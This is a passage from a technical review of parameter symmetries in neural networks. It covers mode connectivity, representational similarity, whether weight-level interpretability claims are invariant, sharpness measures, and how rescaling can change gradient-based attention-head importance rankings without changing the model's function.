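Reordered neurons probably don't cause these barriers. All the models started with the same pretrained neurons in the same positions. When the researchers applied the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, the best match they found left every neuron in place. They acknowledge that a better permutation may exist.

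They also found curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss between models from different clusters. Along such a path, the loss on the shared-word diagnostic rose well above its level at the ends, so the models' behaviour changed even though their MNLI loss barely did.

Barriers did not always sort models by strategy. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but did not form clear clusters. Training BERT's final layer alone before training the rest of the network made the gaps smaller and largely removed the clusters. Plain distance in weight space also grouped the original models well, so it is unclear whether the barrier adds information beyond distance.

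### Networks trained to rely on different cues

The BERT models acquired their shortcuts by chance. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled what image classifiers relied on. In one dataset, they added a 3×3 box to CIFAR-10 photographs, at a position that depended on the class. Networks learn such an easy cue first, so those trained with boxes relied mostly on the box, while those trained without boxes had to use the photograph.

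They define two networks as mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes to the input. A network is invariant to a change, such as moving the box at random, if the change does not raise its loss. This definition of similarity depends only on the networks' outputs, so "mechanism" in this study means which features of the input a network uses, not how it uses them. The two versions of $|x|$ therefore count as mechanistically similar, although their intermediate steps differ.

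Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on data with and without the cues, then tried to join them. A trained quadratic curve between the networks had low loss, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the neurons were matched by their activations. Networks along the curve performed well on the kind of data used to find it but not on images with altered cues. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, up to symmetries of the architecture, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

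If the conjecture is right, fine-tuning may leave a model's reliance on a cue intact, because it often leaves the model linearly connected to its starting point. To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, some with boxes, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 without. They also tried connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the loss. The first rewards a barrier on the line back to the original network, and the second reduces the distance between the average internal representations of images with and without the box. The table gives test accuracy when 60% of the original training images had boxes. In the last column, the right answer is the class that the box indicates.

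| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Box at random | Correct box, unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small steps | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, medium steps | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model classified clean photographs well but still followed the box whenever there was one, so measuring accuracy on clean data alone would have missed the problem. Connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced how often the model followed the box to about the level of guessing.

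Much of the method's effect came from the term that rewards a barrier. On CIFAR-100 with cues in 70% of the training images, accuracy with an unrelated photograph was 21.2% with both terms, 25.5% without the representation term and 88.9% without the barrier term. The method was less successful when 90% of the images had cues, and this accuracy remained at 46.0%. In principle, a network could also satisfy the barrier term by reordering its neurons without changing its reliance on the box, but the experiments show that this did not usually happen.

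These results come from small image classifiers with artificial cues and from BERT, which is far smaller than current language models. The RoBERTa result is a reason not to assume they hold for models with more pretraining.

### Shared neurons and similar representations

Another way to check whether two networks work alike is to look for the same neurons in both. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2016) compared image classifiers trained from different random initial weights. Only some neurons recurred reliably, but groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in both networks even when no single neuron had a counterpart.

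In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated the activations of neurons in five GPT-2 models with different seeds over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. An explanation of a single neuron in one training run may therefore not fit any neuron in another run that performs just as well.

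Researchers also compare networks by their representational similarity matrix, which records how alike a layer's responses to different inputs are. If column $\mu$ of the matrix $H$ holds the activations of all the hidden neurons on input $\mu$, and $v_j$ holds the outputs of neuron $j$ on all the inputs, the similarity matrix is

$$M = H^\top H = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top.$$

Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, so $M$ does not depend on how the neurons are labeled. Theiss and colleagues show that other parameter symmetries can still change $M$ drastically.

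Consider the $|x|$ network on the inputs $1$, $2$ and $-1$. Its first neuron outputs $(1, 2, 0)$ and its second $(0, 0, 1)$. Now add an idle neuron, with outgoing weight zero, that computes $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x)$ and so outputs $(10, 0, 30)$. The similarity matrix changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 2 & 300 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 300 & 0 & 901 \end{pmatrix}.$$

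The network computes $|x|$ both before and after the change. Before the change, the input $1$ resembles $2$ and has nothing in common with $-1$. Afterwards, its similarity to $-1$ is $300$, while that to $2$ is still only $2$.

Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, all the parameter symmetries they consider affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing one of these operations. For activation functions with a scaling symmetry, such as ReLU, they then study how strongly the similarity matrices of equivalent networks can correlate with a fixed reference matrix. The range of possible correlations grows with width until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function the network computes.

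The limits are $1$ and $-1$ for any reference matrix whose off-diagonal entries are not all equal, provided that no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. This condition usually holds when the number of inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, as with a small set of images. For $P$ inputs, $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ neurons beyond the minimum are enough to come arbitrarily close to either limit, which is 189 extra neurons for 20 images. A high similarity score between two networks, or between a network and a brain recording, therefore does not by itself show that they compute similar things.

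Considering only the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove the ambiguity. In these networks, idle neurons have zero weights, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under further conditions, which the exclusive-or networks satisfy, all of these smallest networks have the same similarity matrix at every sufficient width. Weight decay favours small weights, but the theorem does not establish that training reaches the minimum.

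The result shows what equivalent networks could look like, but not how much trained networks vary. It covers only one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries is complete.

### What a barrier implies about mechanism

A loss barrier between networks whose neurons have not been matched does not show whether they work differently inside, since a network also has a barrier with a copy of itself whose neurons are reordered. The conjecture of Lubana and colleagues applies only to barriers that no symmetry can remove, so it cannot be used to interpret the barriers that remain between matched ResNets of ordinary width, which may exist only because the matching missed a permutation. Mismatched neurons are less likely among models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, so a barrier between them is a good reason to test them on unusual inputs, where different behaviour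 would be evidence of different mechanisms.

The absence of a barrier implies even less about whether two networks work the same way. Lubana and colleagues point out that linear models can be linearly connected whatever their mechanisms. Suppose an image has a shape score $s$ and a background score $b$ that are equal throughout the training data. One network outputs $s$ and another outputs $b$. Their average outputs $(1 - t)s + tb$ at mixing weight $t$, which is correct whenever $s = b$, so the training loss is zero along the whole line. But only one of the two networks is right on an image with an unusual background. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same mechanism.

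Even a flat line between networks that compute the same function is not enough. Give the first $|x|$ network a third, idle neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, and average it with the second version. At mixing weight $t$ the result is

$$(1 + t)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t - x) - t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - t.$$

For $x = 3$ this is $3(1 + t) - 2t - t = 3$, and for $x = -3$ it is $(t + 3) - t = 3$. On these two inputs the loss is zero at every $t$, although deleting the first neuron has different effects at the two ends of the path.

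Comparing activations in the intermediate layers does not show whether two connected networks work the same way inside either. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) introduced a stronger property, layerwise linear feature connectivity, in which the averaged network's activations at each layer are proportional to an average of the two networks' activations. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), this property always accompanied linear mode connectivity in the earlier experiments. But an average of activations can combine two different computations, as in the four-neuron example from the previous section.

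Researchers can still use a low barrier after matching as a guide to which neurons to compare. Before applying an explanation of one network to the other, they have to check that the paired neurons respond to the same inputs and that deleting each one has the same effect on its own network.

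## When a statement about weights is a statement about the model

The weights that training produces are one of many settings that compute the same function. This is the basis of a general argument against weight-level explanations:

1. A claim about what a model computes must hold for every weight setting that computes the same function.
2. A parameter symmetry can turn a given weight-level claim from true to false.
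3. That claim therefore describes the chosen weights and not the function.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject one of them. Premise 2 has to be checked separately for each claim, because a symmetry that makes one claim false may not affect another. Premise 1 depends on what the explanation is about. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applies it only to quantities that researchers interpret as properties of the input-output function or of the input itself. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, want invariance for a more practical reason, which is that they expect a description that ignores a network's redundant parameters to be easier to interpret.

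### The argument in exact form

Yao and colleagues state the argument for claims about a network's internal vectors, such as the keys of an attention head. In their account, a complete claim specifies four things:

- a group $G$ of transformations that count as mere changes of description,
- a type of object, such as a direction or a subspace, and how $G$ acts on it,
- a procedure $F$ that computes the object from the internal vectors, and
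- a predicate $P$, which is true or false of the object.

Let $\phi$ be the map from inputs to internal vectors at some place in the network. The claim is then $P(F(\phi))$, and it has to satisfy two conditions for every $g$ in $G$ and every object $m$:

$$F(g \cdot \phi) = g \cdot F(\phi), \qquad P(g \cdot m) = P(m).$$

Together they give $P(F(g \cdot \phi)) = P(g \cdot F(\phi)) = P(F(\phi))$, so the claim has the same truth value in every description.

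For example, suppose the procedure subtracts a model's average internal vector on English texts from its average on French texts. If every internal vector $h$ becomes $Ah$, the difference $v$ becomes $Av$, so the procedure meets the first condition for any invertible $A$. The predicate "$v$ is not zero" also meets the second condition for any such $A$, but "$v$ is longer than 5" meets it only if $A$ preserves lengths, as a rotation does.

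Anyone could pass this test by making $G$ very small. If $G$ contains only the identity, every claim is invariant. Yao and colleagues therefore also require $G$ to contain every transformation that the architecture can produce at that place without changing the function. Their invariance proposition then says that if such a transformation takes the weights $\theta$ to $g \cdot \theta$ and

$$P(F(\phi_{g \cdot \theta})) \neq P(F(\phi_\theta)),$$

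the claim is not a property of the model's function. The proof is short. Both weight settings compute the same function, so knowing the function cannot settle whether the claim is true.

Finding the right symmetry group is harder, and the group depends on which part of the model one examines. Changing the basis between the query and key matrices by an invertible matrix $A$ does not affect the residual stream, but it replaces every key $k$ in the head with $A^{-\top} k$. Lengths and angles may therefore be meaningful in the residual stream but not among the keys.

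The main example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of the keys a model has stored for earlier tokens. It chooses which ones to discard by the cosine similarity between keys in the same head. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 in a head with two-dimensional keys, and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3. The cosine similarities between keys usually change, but all the products $q \cdot k$ stay the same, and so does the attention.

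| | Original head | Equivalent head |
|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
| Key 2 | $(1, -1)$ | $(3, -1)$ |
| Key 3 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Cosine of keys 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cosine of keys 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

A rule that discards one of the two most similar keys would drop key 1 or 3 in the original head, but key 1 or 2 in the equivalent one. RoPE rules out this stretch because the two coordinates of a rotating pair must have the same scale. But different pairs can have different scales, so the same cosines arise in a four-dimensional head where each coordinate in the table belongs to its own pair.

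Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice. They object to explaining its success by cosines, key lengths and principal components, none of which the attention computation determines. They propose a distance that it does determine. Its square is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two keys, and the average runs over the queries $q$ that actually occur, the squared distance is

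$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot \delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top \Omega\, \delta, \qquad \text{where } \Omega = \mathbb{E}[qq^\top].$$

If $\Omega$ is the identity in the original head, the squared distance is $4$ between keys 1 and 2 and $1$ between keys 1 and 3. In the equivalent head, $\Omega$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac19, 1)$ and the differences between the keys become $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$, so the squared distances are still $4$ and $1$.

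### Objections to the first premise

People run one particular set of weights, and its geometry is a fact about the model they run. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that a property that varies among equivalent weights belongs to the particular weights that have it and the training that produced them, and that one must show it is stable across seeds before attributing it to anything more general. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream are an example. An engineer who wants to store a model in 4-bit numbers needs to know about them, but a rotated copy of the model without them makes the same predictions, so they cannot explain those predictions.

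Weights are also evidence about training. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many small language models from different seeds and found that layers with larger query weights tended to have attention heads that varied more from run to run. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves its attention unchanged, so the size of the query weights can't explain what the head attends to. The size can still be a clue to how training went, because nobody rescaled the matrices between training and measurement. Premise 1 doesn't cover claims about training history.

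Another objection is that a good explanation predicts what happens when someone edits the model, and equivalent models can respond differently to the same edit. They do if "the same edit" means changing the same numbers. *Steering* is a common kind of edit that adds a multiple $\alpha$ of some vector $v$ to the internal vector $h$. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a change of basis that replaces $h$ by $Ah$ and the next weight matrix $W$ by $WA^{-1}$. If the steering vector changes to $Av$ as well, the next layer receives

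$$WA^{-1}(Ah + \alpha A v) = W(h + \alpha v),$$

exactly as before. Every edit of this kind has a counterpart in each equivalent model, with identical effects. An explanation in terms of edits is therefore safe if it identifies the edit by something other than its coordinates, for example by the texts from which the researcher computed $v$.

Further training is harder to accommodate, because two networks that compute the same function now need not develop the same way under an optimizer, as Rosario Freytes (2026) points out in *Architecture Before the Formula*. For example, the first neuron of the $|x|$ network has incoming and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$, and a rescaled copy has $(10, 0.1)$. Both output $1$ for $x = 1$. Suppose each is trained on this input for one step of gradient descent towards the output $2$, with squared error and step size $0.01$. The original neuron's weights become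 $(1.02, 1.02)$, and its output rises to $1.04$. The copy's weights become $(10.002, 0.3)$, and its output rises to $3.00$, overshooting the target.

A claim about how a model will respond to fine-tuning therefore need not hold for every weight setting that computes the same function. It should still hold for the settings that respond in the same way, so it should be invariant under a smaller group of transformations. Under SGD, these settings include copies with a rotated residual stream, as explained in the section on changes of basis, but under Adam they generally do not.

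The most serious objection is that networks with the same function can have different mechanisms. The previous section compared two networks that compute $|x|$. With an idle neuron added to the first, their hidden neurons are

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big).$$

The statement "some neuron is active only on negative inputs" is true of the first network and false of the second. By premise 1, it is therefore not a statement about what either model computes. But if a claim has to hold for every network with the same function, no claim about intermediate steps qualifies, and mechanistic interpretability has nothing to study. Rosario Freytes argues that a component's role depends on what produces its input and what uses its output, and that the right standard of equivalence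 depends on the scientific question.

One possible reply is that the function largely fixes the mechanism after all. The uniqueness theorems for tanh networks support this for small networks without redundant neurons. For a broader class of models, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a weaker result: under standard assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). The two $|x|$ networks fit this pattern. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the first network's neurons, the second network's middle neuron is

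$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) = 1 - h_1 + h_2 + h_3,$$

and the other two are the same. The hidden layers contain the same information, up to an affine map, but this does not pair the middle neurons with each other, and deleting the first neuron still has different effects in the two networks.

A better reply is to weaken the premise. A claim about *how* a model computes should hold for every weight setting on the model's orbit under the architecture's symmetries, but it need not hold for every setting that computes the same function. Reordering neurons, rescaling them or changing the basis inside a head only changes how the computation is written, and every intermediate quantity has an exact counterpart. These transformations work for any weights, so they cannot reflect what the network learned in training. Converting one $|x|$ network into the other, by contrast, depends on an identity that holds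 for those particular weights.

The weaker premise still rules out many explanations, including any that rely on the cosines between keys. It also allows explanations to differ between networks that compute the same function, as they should if the networks work differently.

### What the symmetries do to neurons and heads

Permutation is the best-known parameter symmetry and does the least harm to explanations, because it only renames neurons. The notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* raises a more serious worry. Suppose unit 37 of a network represents the face of someone's grandmother. If hidden layers could be rotated the way factors can in a statistical factor model, equivalent networks would exist in which no single unit represents her face, and this network would have such a unit only by luck.

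For hidden layers with an ordinary activation function, the known symmetries do not allow this. ReLU, for example, permits only reordering and positive rescaling. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues proved in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) that if the ReLU symmetries map a finite set of directions to itself, every direction in the set lies along a coordinate axis. Since each axis corresponds to a neuron, the neurons are the only individual directions these symmetries single out.

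To test whether this matters for interpretation, Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection, a method that counts how many units match a concept from a fixed list. They measured the activations of a ResNet-50 image classifier in coordinates rotated progressively away from the neurons. The rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. It caused no such drop in a version of the network without a ReLU at the point of measurement, and in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there, the number rose. Both of these models had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. These results support studying individual neurons where an activation function acts on them, but not individual coordinates elsewhere.

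An attention head's structure doesn't single out any individual query coordinate, although RoPE singles out pairs of them. Without RoPE, a suitable change of basis can turn any nonzero linear combination of the query coordinates into the first coordinate. If some combination responds to French text, one equivalent head has a single coordinate that responds to French, and another has the same response spread over all its coordinates. Even the weak claim "some query coordinate responds to French" is therefore true of some equivalent heads and false of others, whereas reordering neurons never changes whether some neuron responds to French.

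### Six claims about weights

In a ReLU network, "this weight is large" is not a statement about the model, because rescaling can make any nonzero weight as large as one likes without changing the network's output. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) reports that randomly rescaling small trained ReLU networks changed the measured output by about $10^{-17}$, which is rounding error, so no experiment on the outputs could have detected the rescaling.

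The smooth activations in most transformers rule out this rescaling, but a rotation of the residual stream still mixes all of a neuron's input weights. Once the normalization gains are merged into the weights, the rotation preserves the length of the neuron's input weight vector. In a SwiGLU layer, this length is fixed for a unit's gate weights but not for its up weights, which can be rescaled separately.

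The claim "neuron 7 detects curves" is true for only one labelling of the neurons, so premise 2 holds and the claim describes the parameterization. This matters little, however, because the number 7 only tells other researchers where to look in a particular file, and nobody thinks that the model computes anything with it. The explanation consists of the neuron's connections and what activates it, and both stay with the neuron when its number changes.

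**"Some neuron detects curves"** remains true when neurons are reordered. It also remains true under positive rescaling, provided that "detects" doesn't rely on a fixed threshold. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies its activation by 10, which can make "its activation exceeds 5 on curves" change from false to true but doesn't affect whether curves activate it more strongly than anything else. The claim is about mechanism, and it may be false for a network that computes the same function in another way, as the two $|x|$ networks show.

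Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, made claims of the type "this column of the query matrix encodes French." They defined a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including the query and key matrices. They treat vectors as rows, so a column of their query matrix contains the weights that produce one query coordinate. To find language-specific neurons, they estimated how much the layer's output would change if they set each neuron to zero, and kept the neurons that mattered for every text in a given language.

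Setting such a column to zero removes one term from the sum $q \cdot k = q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2 + \dots$. A change of basis preserves the sum but not the separate terms. In the earlier example, one head has identity query and key matrices, and its equivalent copy has both matrices rotated by 45 degrees. Setting the first query coordinate to zero in each head therefore removes a different term.

| Residual stream at both positions | Score before deletion | After deletion, original | After deletion, rotated |
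|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first coordinate contributes half of both scores in the original head, but none of one score and all of the other in the rotated copy. If French texts produced the vector $(1, -1)$ and English texts $(1, 1)$, the first coordinate would be "French-specific" in the rotated head but not in the original.

The models in the study, Vicuna and Mistral, both use RoPE, which limits the problem. The allowed changes of basis can mix the two coordinates that RoPE rotates together, but not coordinates from different pairs, so each pair contributes the same amount to the attention score in every equivalent copy of the model. A claim about a pair of columns could therefore hold in every copy even if a claim about a single column does not.

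The experiment still shows that the deletions removed something the model needs. Deleting about 0.13% of the neurons, in the MLP layers as well as in attention, reduced Vicuna's average score for summarizing non-English texts from 26.6 to 0.37, while deleting the same number at random left it at 26.7. But the same procedure could select different columns in an equivalent copy, so it does not establish that the query columns it found are natural units of the model. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) defines a neuron more narrowly, as a column of an MLP layer's first matrix together with the activation function that follows it. This definition avoids the problem because the activation function fixes the axis.

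The claim that a query-key product links two directions $a$ and $b$ in the residual stream means that $a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, b$ is large. Changes of basis inside the head cancel in the product. Rotating the residual stream by $Q$ turns the product into $Q W_Q^\top W_K Q^\top$, and the number stays the same if the directions also become $Qa$ and $Qb$. They do if we define them by their role, such as the embeddings of two tokens, but not if we give them as fixed lists of coordinates. With RoPE, there is one such number for each distance between the tokens.

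An invariant claim can still be unimportant, because the two directions may never occur together in real text, as with the large virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny language model. A high score also does not guarantee strong attention, because the softmax weights each key by its score relative to the scores of the other keys.

**"Removing this head lowers accuracy."** Removing a head usually means replacing its output with zero. Changes of basis inside the head do not affect its output, and a rotation of the residual stream rotates the output but leaves zero unchanged. The drop in accuracy is therefore the same for every copy of the model on the orbit, as long as the corresponding head is removed. Replacing the output with its average over many texts also gives the same drop for every copy, because the average rotates with the output. The two kinds of removal can give different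 results, so the claim has to specify which was used and on what data.

Heads with the same query-key product are an exception, because one can shift value-output product from one to the other without changing what the layer computes. Depending on the split, removing the first head might eliminate their whole joint contribution or only half of it. Exact duplicates are rare, but a trained model may contain heads that nearly duplicate each other or take over when another fails, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the removed head does nothing. Kim's audits also show that head importance scores based on gradients with respect to the weight matrices can change with the basis, even though the effect of removing a head does not.

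### Differences between training runs

Whether a claim depends on coordinates is separate from whether it varies between training runs, and all four combinations occur. Coordinate dependence concerns equivalent copies of one network, and we can often determine it with algebra, without any training. Only experiments can show whether a claim varies between training runs, which usually produce networks that compute different functions.

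| | Similar in independent runs | Different in independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in all equivalent copies** | Attention patterns of first-layer heads in an eight-layer language model | Whether a network adds numbers modulo $p$ by multiplying coordinates or by averaging points |
| **Different in some equivalent copies** | A few coordinates of the residual stream are unusually large after training with Adam | Neuron 7 detects curves |

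The outlier coordinates show why stability across seeds, which Yao and colleagues ask for, cannot replace a check of the symmetries. If Adam produces these coordinates in every run, the pattern is a reliable fact about training with Adam, but rotating the residual stream still removes it without changing any prediction.

The entry on attention patterns comes from Bali and colleagues, who trained 50 copies each of models with two, four and eight layers, and five copies each of larger ones. They ran the same prompts through two copies and compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention proportions. Each head's score was its similarity to the best match in the same layer of the other copy. For the model in the table, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

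The choice of coordinates cannot explain this instability. Attention proportions do not depend on the basis inside a head, and searching for each head's best match accounts for the order of the heads. The score may even overstate the stability, because several heads can share the same match. An explanation of a middle-layer head can thus be correct for every equivalent copy of its network without applying to any head in another run. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made the heads of the deeper models considerably more stable and barely changed their perplexity. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

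Godfrey and colleagues separated differences in the order and scale of neurons from differences in what the neurons respond to. They took pairs of small image classifiers trained from different seeds and connected the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through an added layer. When the added layer could apply any affine map, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, the loss of accuracy was larger but stayed below 10 percentage points at all but one of the places they tried. Order and scale therefore account for much of the difference between the runs. The remaining gap suggests that the neurons also respond to different things, although the search for the best reordering was approximate and may have exaggerated the gap.

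The results of an analysis can also vary because of its own randomness, and Karasan's experiments separate this from the effect of coordinates. He examined a method that uses a language model's internal vectors to decide whether a retrieved text contains the answer to a question. One step shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the axes. Changing the basis without changing the model's function altered a median of 26% of the decisions. Repeating the shuffles with new random seeds in the original basis altered none of 1,200 decisions. The experiment did not vary the training seed, so it does not show how much the decisions would differ between training runs.

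Mode connectivity is mainly relevant to how training runs differ. To show that a claim about weights depends on the choice of coordinates, we need two weight settings that compute exactly the same function. A parameter symmetry provides them, but points along a low-loss path usually compute different functions. Neuron matching connects the two questions, because if it removes the loss barrier between two runs, that suggests part of their apparent difference was only in how the neurons were labelled.

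## Importance scores that change while the function does not

Some weight-level explanations are a single number, such as a score for how much a model depends on an attention head. If the score comes from derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, a parameter symmetry can change the score without changing the model's predictions. Researchers first ran into this problem while trying to explain why trained networks generalize to data outside the training set.

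### Sharp and flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp if small changes to the weights make the loss rise steeply. The flat minima that training finds tend to generalize better, and one hypothesis was that flatness is the reason. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's function, and therefore without changing how well it generalizes.

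For example, take the first neuron of the $|x|$ network, with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, and use the squared error on $x = 1$. The loss is $(vw - 1)^2$, and at any minimum its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

$$2\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & vw \\ vw & w^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is a standard measure of sharpness. Here it equals $2(v^2 + w^2)$, which is $4$ for the weights $(1, 1)$ and about $200$ for the equivalent rescaled weights $(10, 0.1)$. Adding $0.1$ to the outgoing weight raises the loss to $0.01$ for the first pair and to $1$ for the second.

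Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has equivalent copies whose Hessians have an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue, unless the minimum's Hessian is zero. The highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum also depends on which copy is measured, because one can shrink the incoming weights until the point where they are all zero, and the network's output is constant, lies within that distance. The volume of the connected region where the loss stays within some tolerance cannot distinguish between minima with nonzero weights, because it is infinite for all of them. Dinh and colleagues found no similar construction for a version of sharpness that searches only a random subset of directions.

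Later measures take the symmetry into account, starting with proposals such as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The best known is adaptive sharpness, from *ASAM* (2021):

$$\max_{\lVert \epsilon / |\theta| \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta).$$

Because the division is entry by entry, large weights can move further than small ones, as *SAMSON* (2022) explains. With $\rho = 0.1$, the outgoing weight in the example can change by $0.1$ in the original neuron and by $0.01$ in the copy, and either change moves the output from $1$ to $1.1$.

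Other measures replace ordinary distance in weight space. *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) uses a distance derived from the loss surface. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) belongs to a line of work based on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites an argument that sharpness in transformers needs to be defined on a quotient space, where each orbit counts as a single point, because transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling.

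Such corrections are now common. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), for example, reports both adaptive and ordinary sharpness because it compares solutions from different optimizers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) penalizes both sharpness and weight size, since a rescaling that reduces one often increases the other.

Making sharpness measures independent of the coordinates did not make them reliable predictors of generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concluded that even invariant sharpness is a poor indicator of generalization in modern settings, although the two correlate in some restricted cases. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

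### How rescaling changes a head's gradient score

Rescaling changes first derivatives as well as second ones, which affects the practice of ranking attention heads by gradient magnitude. Dividing a head's query matrix by $c$ and multiplying its key matrix by $c$ leaves its attention unchanged. A small change to the new query matrix has the same effect as a change $c$ times as large to the old one, so the query gradient becomes $c$ times as large. By the same reasoning, the key gradient becomes $1/c$ times as large. If $a$ and $b$ are the sums of the squared entries of the original query and key gradients, the head's squared score is

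$$S(c)^2 = a c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.$$

Its smallest value is $2\sqrt{ab}$, at $c^2 = \sqrt{b/a}$. It has no largest value, because the first term grows without limit as $c$ increases and the second as $c$ approaches zero.

Suppose a layer has two heads, with $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(4, 4)$. Their squared scores are $2$ and $8$, so the second head ranks higher. Rescaling the first head by $c = 3$ raises its squared score to $9 + \tfrac19 \approx 9.11$, so it now ranks higher, although the layer still computes the same function.

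Kim proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of any number of heads. The proof is a recipe:

1. Choose a number $T$ larger than $2\sqrt{ab}$ for every head.
2. Give the heads the target values $T + 1$, $T + 2$ and so on, in the desired order.
3. Rescale each head so that its squared score equals its target $s$, using $c^2 = \big(s + \sqrt{s^2 - 4ab}\big)/(2a)$.

The theorem requires that both gradients of every head are nonzero and that each head can be rescaled independently. In grouped-query attention, the theorem therefore applies to groups of heads. It also covers value and output matrices, the units of SwiGLU layers and the components of LoRA adapters.

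Kim used the recipe on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in one layer. The scales ranged from $0.159$ to $4.53$. No prediction changed, and the logits moved by less than $0.00001$.

### Kim's audits

The theorem shows what rescaling can do in principle. To see how it affects actual decisions, Kim ran the same test on many trained models:

1. Rescale a model by an exact symmetry.
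2. Check that its logits and predictions are the same up to rounding error, and discard the run if they are not.
3. Compute the gradient scores before and after rescaling.
4. Compare the decisions based on those scores, such as which heads to delete.
5. Repeat the comparison with a score that should not change.

The main series consisted of 66 audits of BERT-like models on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each audit rescaled either the query-key or the value-output pairs in one layer of 12 heads, with a different scale between $0.125$ and $10$ for each head.

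| Effect of rescaling | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the three top-scoring heads that stayed the same | 1/3 | 0 to 1 |
| Mean score after rescaling, relative to before | 2.98 | 1.98 to 3.52 |
| Clipping decisions that changed | 20.8% | 6.25% to 50% |

Picking three of the 12 heads at random would preserve a quarter of the top three on average, so the typical result was only slightly better than chance. Rescaling had much less effect on gradients with respect to the input, as it should. In an image classifier, the gradient with respect to the pixels stayed almost exactly the same.

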